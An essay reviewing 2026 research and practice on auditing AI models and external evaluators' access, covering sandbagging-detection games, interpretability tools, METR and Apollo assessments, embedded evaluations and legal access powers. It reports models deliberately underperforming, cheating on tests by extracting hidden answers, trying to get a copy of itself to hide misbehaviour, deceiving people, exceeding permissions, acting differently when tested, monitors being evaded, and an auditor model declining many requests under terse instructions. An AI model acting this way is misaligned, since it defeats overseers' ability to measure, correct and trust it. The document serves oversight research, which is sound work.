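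The auditors also had good white-box evidence that they did not use. They had trained probes to detect dishonesty from a model's activations, and the probes gave clearly raised scores to the underperforming model that the auditors recommended. But the probes also reacted to harmless habits, such as an honest model's double negatives, and the auditors did not trust them enough to change their verdict.

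Fine-tuning worked best. The auditors trained a model on a single worked example from a test and measured how much its score on that test improved. One example can teach a model little, so a large jump suggests that the ability was already there. This exposed one of the underperformers. Taylor and colleagues later found that the same method raised the other's score by about 35 percentage points on the test where it held back, but the auditors had run out of time before trying this. The method also produces false alarms, since an honest model and the trusted one each gained 10 points on some questions. The gain can overstate how much a model held back, because the model that gained 35 points had been holding back only 13.

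Fine-tuning measures a model's ability more convincingly than it tests the model's honesty. After training on one example, both underperformers scored at least as well as they could have without holding back. An auditor who wants to know whether a model can do something dangerous can use that score without deciding whether the model had been holding back.

The comparison of access between the two phases is confounded, because the same people examined the same models in both and had more time in the second. The difficulty of the models also affected the results. In a practice game with five simpler models, the auditors had 40 hours and could only query the models. They caught one of two underperformers and raised no false alarms. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models and one team of auditors are too few to estimate detection rates.

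### Having the weights and being able to compute with them

An auditor can have all of a network's weights but no means of computing with them. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, tested the effects of weight access and computation separately. They trained networks of 105 to 38,401 weights to predict deaths among simulated patients with a brain haemorrhage. Most of the networks contained a planted relationship, such as a risk that rises only when two laboratory values are both high. The auditor, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, worked under one of three conditions. It received the weights as text, with no tools; a calculator that contained the weights; or a calculator that returned only the network's predictions.

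Without tools, Astra recovered the planted relationship in all 12 attempts on networks of 353 weights, but in only 8 of 12 on networks of 3,457. With a calculator, it succeeded in all 39 attempts, including those on the largest networks and 12 in which it could see only predictions. It raised no false alarms in 21 attempts on networks without a planted relationship.

The wording of the instructions also affected how often Astra declined requests to audit or repair a network. With one-sentence instructions, it declined 17 of 21 requests, giving reasons such as the lack of a unique answer. After Liu and Yang added a paragraph telling it to choose the most defensible assumptions and state them, it declined none of 24.

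One network was trained on records that left out many deaths among women farmers over 65. Astra, using a calculator, identified this group in all six attempts. A medical board that checked the predictions against the same records would have found nothing wrong, because the predictions matched the recorded outcomes. Astra looked for patients whose predicted risk was out of line with their other characteristics. This can reveal errors in the records, but a group's risk may also really be unusual, and only better data can distinguish the two cases.

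Other attempts to read weights without running code had similar difficulties. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 received the complete weights of small image-recognition networks as text. It did local arithmetic accurately and recovered some real structure, apparently by recognising patterns from familiar datasets and designs, but the experiment found no evidence that it could trace the computation of an arbitrary network. *Weight Oracles* (2026) trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to predict a small transformer's output from its weights. At one stage its accuracy stalled at 45%, about what a program can achieve while ignoring an entire set of those weights. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of combining many calculations in a single pass, not to a lack of access.

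We would expect these results if an auditor is a test with limited computing power, because such a test can't use information it can't process. But they don't show that weights are useless in general, because Liu and Yang's networks were tiny and the planted effects were large enough to find with ordinary queries. Even the women farmers made up about 4% of patients. A fault that affects one input in a billion would be much harder to find with queries.

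### How far to believe a list of faults

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) also tested Astra on models trained with real patients' data from a large stroke trial. They trained eight models and planted one flaw in each of 24 copies. The flaw was either a group of patients whose predicted risk was too low, a risk factor whose effect was reversed, or a sudden step in risk with no medical basis. Astra audited all 32 models three times using only queries and was not told which ones had planted flaws.

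Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 attempts. The three attempts on each model always agreed, so the attempts count as only 24 independent cases, and the 95% interval for the success rate is 80% to 99%. A script that Liu and Yang wrote with the three kinds of flaw in mind found all 24. Astra's descriptions of the two clean neural networks accounted for 95.1% of the variation in the networks' predictions when it also had their weights, and 94.7% when it could only query them.

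Astra also reported many other problems, about 17 per attempt on the clean models and 10 on the flawed ones. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed. Most of the failed reports described something present in the model but too small to pass the check, but 15% of the checkable reports described something the program could not find at all.

Astra reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 attempts on clean models. If a regulator expects one model in ten to have a serious flaw and suspects every model in which Astra reports a problem, only about 11% of the suspected models would be flawed, barely more than the 10% expected before the audit.

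The order of the list helps distinguish flawed models from clean ones. The planted flaw came first in 68 of 72 attempts on flawed models, while the first problem passed the check in only 6 of 24 attempts on clean models. If the regulator acts only when the first problem on the list passes the check, about 30% of the models it acts against will have a serious flaw. The figure could be higher, because a model without a planted flaw may still have a natural one.

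### Training data and earlier versions

Auditors sometimes receive training data along with the weights, so it is hard to tell which helped. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that query-only audits found nothing unless the auditors already knew whom a model favoured. The paper also reports that screening the training data flagged suspicious examples.

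A good white-box tool may partly make up for missing data. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained pairs of models to put activations into words. The first describes an activation in a short text, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that text. Both are rewarded for accurate reconstructions. In tests on a model that its makers had deliberately misaligned, auditing agents with this tool did better than those without it, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. Anthropic also used the tool before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, and found cases in which the model's activations indicated that it was being evaluated but its answers did not mention this.

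Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that comparing each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning helps an auditor discover hidden behaviours. This requires the weights from before and after fine-tuning, so an auditor who receives only the finished model cannot make the comparison.

Shone and Dunlap also examined models after "unlearning", a kind of training meant to remove hazardous knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. An auditor therefore needs more than a model's ordinary answers to confirm a developer's claim that the model no longer has dangerous knowledge.

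### Behaviours that nobody planted

Planting a property lets experimenters score results against a known answer, but a planted property may be easier to find than a natural one. Training a model on a narrow set of examples can leave unusually clear traces in its activations. In an early draft by Cywiński and colleagues, white-box tools looked unrealistically effective on the secret-word models, so the team mixed ten times as many unrelated conversations into the training data.

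Planting a property can also make it harder to find. In the UK institute's game, people trained models directly to underperform and tried to defeat the auditors. A model that deliberately underperformed without such direct training might reveal this in its written reasoning, although it might also adapt when auditors tried to elicit its full ability.

The choice of training method can affect the results more than the choice of tools. In the experiment with 56 versions of Llama, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the training method that was easiest to audit and 22.2% for the hardest. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an agent searched for planted biases in models for clinical use. Its success with queries correlated strongly (0.79) with how often a model put its bias into words.

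Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied models without planting behaviours in them. They ran the models on tens of thousands of prompts, most of them from real users, and had an AI agent look for odd behaviour and investigate its causes by editing the prompts. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

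The researchers then asked a second agent to predict whether a particular edit would change a model's behaviour. Activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and the tool that puts activations into words did not improve its predictions over those it made from the conversation alone, though all three kinds of tool had helped auditors find planted behaviours. This held for both target models and for all three models used to make the predictions. The tools' output usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that caused it. But for the edits that did change the behaviour, the tool that puts activations into words explicitly connected the two in only 0.6% of cases.

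This is the best evidence so far that success on planted behaviours may not carry over to natural ones, but it concerns a narrow task. The second agent could read activations but not alter them, so the experiment did not test steering. An auditor with query access could make an edit and compare the answers, so it would not need to predict the edit's effect. A full investigation of this kind cost about one to two dollars.

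### Interpretability at the end of 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed for a complete explanation of how neural networks work, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on December 3, the team says that this has proven difficult and that it now concentrates on research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its tools for turning internal activity into text are already useful, but not yet reliable enough to be a primary safeguard. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

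An auditor can therefore use these tools to find leads and then check them with queries or fine-tuning. Finding nothing is weak evidence that nothing is there, because the tools describe only part of what a network computes.

White-box tools may also become more useful relative to queries as models become more capable. Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 as their agent, and they expect that more capable agents may need less help to use a tool well. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey's team fears that outputs and written reasoning will reveal less as models improve. If so, auditors may need access to activations to get evidence they could once find in a transcript.

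## What access outside evaluators have had, and what they found

When outsiders examine a commercial AI system, there is no planted fault to check their findings against, so we can learn little from the evaluations of 2025 and 2026 about how often evaluators are right. We can still ask what access each finding required. Many of the most detailed evaluations come from METR, a non-profit that tests the most capable AI models.

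### Tests of finished models

Most outside evaluations have been short tests of a model just before its release. The time evaluators have had before release has ranged from none to more than 20 working days. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the purpose of such testing as confirming or adding evidence to the company's claims about critical capabilities and safeguards.

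METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 drew on the model's answers, its written reasoning, and a checklist of assurances. Lucas Sato of METR later listed what the published version left out: details of the checklist, some longer extracts from the reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. Sato said none of these cuts affected the conclusions.

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR could query the final model and a "railfree" version, read their raw reasoning, and see OpenAI's updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. This is query access on the formal ladder, with some additions that the ladder doesn't include.

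METR wanted to measure the model's *time horizon*, meaning how long a software task takes a human when the model succeeds at such tasks half the time. But the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it hid code in an intermediate submission to reveal the contents of the secret tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how one counts such attempts.

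| How METR counts cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

An evaluator who saw only whether each submission passed would have got the last figure. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It relied instead on the general trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that the model was not far beyond others of its time.

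OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company, including some in which the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported such incidents, because OpenAI's monitoring would then probably catch worse ones too. METR would worry more about a future model with far fewer visible faults. Such a model might be better behaved, or training might have taught it to evade the monitors, and a test of the finished model could look the same in both cases. METR says a traditional evaluation before release cannot determine which explanation is right, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

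METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. The two sides had an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential material, and METR says it changed no conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

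### Models that recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell tests from real use and to behave differently in each. Because of it, a failure rate measured in tests may not hold in real use. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that this is making black-box tests less valuable, especially tests for deception. Apollo specialises in tests for deception and would benefit from better access, but it also has measurements to support its argument.

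Models sometimes state in their reasoning that they are probably being tested. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo, put the rate at 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for some experimental models. He also described models that searched for files with names like "grader.py" and reasoned about what the grader wanted. By May 2026, companies had recorded remarks about being tested from Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark in their system cards, the reports they publish with new models.

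A model's remarks about being tested do not show whether that awareness changes its behaviour, so Apollo and OpenAI edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3. Removing the passages about being in a test raised the share of cases with covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. In the first comparison, an ordinary test would have missed nearly half of the covert actions. The starting rates differed, so the size of the effect probably depends on the set-up.

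How much this matters for a certificate depends on which tests a model recognises. Suppose a model recognises a share a of the test prompts, behaves perfectly on all of those, and fails on a share f of the rest. The test then measures a failure rate of

(1 − a) × f

If a is 0.16 and recognition has nothing to do with the content of the prompts, a certified limit of 1 failure in 1,000 should be about 1.2 in 1,000, which is a small correction. But a low average rate of recognition gives an auditor little assurance. If only 1% of the prompts give the model a real opportunity for sabotage, and it recognises exactly those, its overall rate is just 1%, yet the test finds no sabotage however often the auditor repeats it.

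Readings of models' internal activations have shown that models are aware of being tested more often than they say. When Anthropic examined Claude Mythos Preview, the model mentioned being in a test in 0.8% of cases, while readings of its activations indicated unspoken awareness in 6.5%. Using a tool that puts activations into words, Anthropic found signs of awareness in 16% of cases where the model never mentioned it. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns associated with this awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misbehaviour became somewhat more common.

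Anthropic took these readings on its own models. We have no independent record of which tests a model recognised, so we can't say whether 6.5% or 16% is too high or too low. The probes in the UK institute's auditing game also reacted to harmless habits. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, says that outside evaluators such as Apollo and METR lack the time and access for rigorous testing.

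Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to be able to fine-tune models, test versions with fewer safeguards, and see raw reasoning and intermediate activations. If a company suppresses a model's awareness of being tested when it runs its own evaluations, Apollo wants outsiders to be able to do the same. More generally, it wants them to get every kind of access the company's own evaluators used, unless the company can show that this is unnecessary.

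Apollo calls all of this white-box access, but most of it does not require handing over weights. The experiment on o3 required only permission to edit the model's reasoning, which a company could grant through an interface. A company could also offer fine-tuning and a switch that suppresses awareness in this way. Apollo suggests working in isolated environments to protect secrets. Its advice to assume that awareness always materially distorts black-box results seems a sensible precaution, though measurements so far show this only for some models and some kinds of behaviour.

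### Evidence from inside the companies

Evaluators can also avoid the problem by looking at what models do in real work. METR did this in its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, which covered several companies. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how the companies themselves used the models.

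In the report, METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

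METR could assess agents' ability partly with queries. It used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. Where progress was easy to check, agents completed software projects that would take an expert days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategy and stealth.

The evidence on motive came largely from incidents, some public and some that the companies had reported privately to METR. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions in order to finish, or to appear to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain lasting power. It gave little weight to benchmarks of how models tend to behave or to staged demonstrations of misalignment.

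The findings on monitoring relied most on help from the companies. METR judged that reading the agents' reasoning was likely to work as a safeguard, because the most advanced models needed written reasoning for hard tasks. Information about the models' architecture showed that they could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. The companies also told METR that they had not deliberately trained the reasoning to look legible, but that evidence is only as reliable as their word. An evaluator with only queries could test how well the models did without written reasoning, as METR also did, but could not have used the architecture to rule out long chains of unwritten reasoning.

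One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its agents. Posing as a misbehaving AI, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but monitors that could read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost at once. METR concluded in early 2026 that current models would find it very hard to do the same, because the monitors can read their reasoning. Lindsey reports progress in models' unwritten reasoning, which may already weaken that conclusion.

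METR thinks this broad, deep access let it state a limit on the risk without the caveats of its earlier projects. For risks from misalignment, it also considers periodic assessments of a whole company more promising than assessing each model when it goes on sale.

### Six reviews of one company

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments several times, with varying access. For a pilot in 2025, METR received redacted and unredacted drafts and obtained more evidence in writing and in conversation. In March 2026, METR reviewed an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and found that it generally presented the evidence clearly (METR, 2026).

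A review in May was much more critical. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report, which discussed the risks of AI taking over AI research, did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey about the use of models, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it. A reader can find these faults in the argument without any access to the model.

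*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) is based only on the company's internal report of August 2026. The reviewers describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed it but made no redactions.

The last two reviews appeared on November 5. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people from August 12 to October 29, and that METR received no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) says METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal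 data on performance, computing power, staffing and surveys. METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports a central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other methods of analysis, and Lorica notes that it drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. So it is imprecise even with this much access. But an outsider with only the finished models could not have attempted it, because the estimate requires scores for unreleased models and figures on staff and computing power.

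Access to the private version of Anthropic's August report also showed that its emphasis differed from that of Anthropic's public statement. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic had told the public that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2. It considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

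The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because companies attach commitments to thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of mid-July were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Conclusions without the evidence

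Readers have to take much of the November assessment on trust. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. The assessment includes a table of the evidence METR could and could not discuss.

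Apollo Research argues for giving outsiders access to training, partly because a third party can review sensitive internals and report only its conclusion. This makes the developer's claim more credible without revealing secrets. A distinguisher also reports only a single bit, but that bit is meaningful because everyone knows in advance which test produced it.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that no such tests exist yet for the risk of losing control of AI. Companies don't make standardised claims that outsiders could confirm or refute, and no settled methods exist for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control. Cotra therefore worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, and that safety standards cannot develop from opaque judgement.

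The November assessment supports Cotra on this point. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain. If experts who have seen the evidence can reasonably disagree about it, a reader who has seen only the verdict doesn't know whether another competent evaluator would have reached the same one.

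### Embedded assessment

Leading AI companies promised outsiders much closer access in September 2026, after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the incident arose much earlier in development than outsiders usually test a model, so no test of the final version could have caught it.

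The same month, GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI policy, published *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which describes how closer access could work. In an *embedded assessment*, independent evaluators get much the same access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents as an employee. Jacob Charnock, Stephen Casper and Alejandro Tlaie, who had all argued earlier for access beyond queries, helped write the paper.

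They give two main reasons for having evaluators work inside the company. Some risks depend on how the company uses and governs its models internally, and evaluators working there can study these in more depth and change direction as they learn. Working inside is also more secure than sending sensitive material out.

GovAI recommends that assessments start with how companies monitor their internal agents, what those agents are permitted to do, and whether the models are aligned. It says assessments should be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for raising concerns. Its paper also examines how to set the scope, duration and timing of assessments, how evaluators gather information, and the terms on which they are engaged.

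According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), embedded evaluations could fail if evaluators do not get the access they need, have too few resources, or produce findings that have little influence on the company's decisions.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access" and would publish its results. It also named SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess.

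### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-like access in September. On November 16 the company announced pilots with four organisations, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI says it will provide some of the resources its own researchers use, such as model checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

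Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six people to work inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models could covertly work against their developers. They would assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

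METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures the company's tests may have missed. It can sample checkpoints and study records from that run, and it sets its own priorities within these limits. METR and OpenAI have also tentatively agreed on a further assessment of OpenAI's monitors.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse the internals of models during training. It will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

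Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which the non-profit will review how OpenAI tests its models' alignment. Transluce can query a handful of models, including at least one internal model, and read raw reasoning, selected tests, many earlier transcripts and safety documents. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access.

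The terms of publication matter as much as the access. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how redactions limit its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

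Transluce has editorial control over its report, subject to similar redactions, but is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even if it finds serious problems in them. The full report, including those results, goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, to which Transluce can also take disputes.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the access was too narrow. Von Arx said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. Von Arx argued that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied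 that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained in writing that OpenAI now took the full scope of the assessment to be "one part of one model's training", according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching any definitive finding.

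If Meinke is right, Apollo could say something about the training claim for one model, and very little about the other three claims. The claim that models have not attempted subversion in internal use covers all such use, and part of one training run includes none of it. OpenAI had agreed to a two-stage assessment, so the dispute may partly be about timing. But it shows how much an assessment depends on who interprets its scope. Apollo had at least secured the right to explain its working conditions in public. Without that right, outsiders might not have learned of the problem until the final report, if at all.

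### Where these cases fall on the ladder

The formal levels of access describe only part of what evaluators received. The OpenAI rows in the table show access announced in the agreements, not access that evaluators have already used.

| Evaluation | Nearest formal level | Access outside the ladder |
|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | Query access | Raw reasoning, incidents, a questionnaire |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | Query access to internal models | Facts about design and training, monitoring, a researcher on site |
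| METR on Anthropic's misalignment report | None | The company's internal report |
| METR on Anthropic's research | None | Data on staff, computing and performance; interviews |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Query access, including checkpoints | Training data and records, monitoring, researchers |
| METR at OpenAI | Query access to checkpoints | Records of one training run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Query access | Internal tests, old transcripts, safety documents |
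| Goodfire at OpenAI | Close to code access | Monitoring of training |

Some of the most consequential findings are in the rows with no formal level. For example, METR concluded that Anthropic's public wording about a factor of 2 was less informative than it could have been, and it did not need to read model weights or send prompts to reach that conclusion.

The ladder of records, queries and code does not include access during training, because it counts each checkpoint as a separate program. Whether training removed a fault or taught the model to hide it is a question about the whole sequence of checkpoints, and an auditor with complete code access to the last checkpoint has only the end of that sequence.

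Access to people and procedures matters because many safety claims are about the software, staff and rules a company has around its model, such as whether monitors cover every agent and what happens after an alarm. Evaluators can test some of these claims directly, as METR's researcher did at Anthropic, but to check others they need to interview people who are free to answer.

Evaluators' freedom to publish affects what everyone else can learn. METR published its lightweight October review without redactions, but most of the best evidence in its far deeper November assessment was redacted. A company has to redact more when evaluators see more confidential material, so a regulator that relies on published reports could learn less from an evaluation with better access, unless it can also read the unredacted version.

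### Access by law and by pledge

All of these evaluations depended on a company's consent, but the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission powers that don't require it. The Commission can request documents from the provider of a general-purpose model. If the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through an interface or by further technical means, including source code, and can fine a provider that refuses. The Act as adopted in 2024 set these powers to apply from August 2, 2026, four months ago.

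The wording covers query access and, through "further technical means", probably weights. It gives METR and Apollo no right of access unless the Commission appoints them. The EU's code of practice adds more detail on companies' own evaluations. Apollo Research notes that "adequate access" for in-house evaluators includes written reasoning and, as appropriate, activations, gradients and output probabilities. Apollo wants official guidelines to clarify what access outside evaluators should get.

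California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they approach catastrophic risks, including their use of third parties to assess those risks, but it does not require them to hire an auditor. New York City's law on hiring tools requires an audit but largely limits the auditor to historical data. Neither law gives outside evaluators a right to query a frontier model or to interview the staff who trained it.

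According to Anthropic, the companies also pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators by December 31, 2026. OpenAI presents its four agreements as meeting this commitment, and Mowshowitz thinks that is plausibly true, although they fall short of what Altman promised in September. A pledge to have an auditor is easy to meet if it doesn't specify what the auditor may see, for how long, and what it may publish. METR's review of an internal report, which Anthropic had the right to veto, would arguably have met this one.
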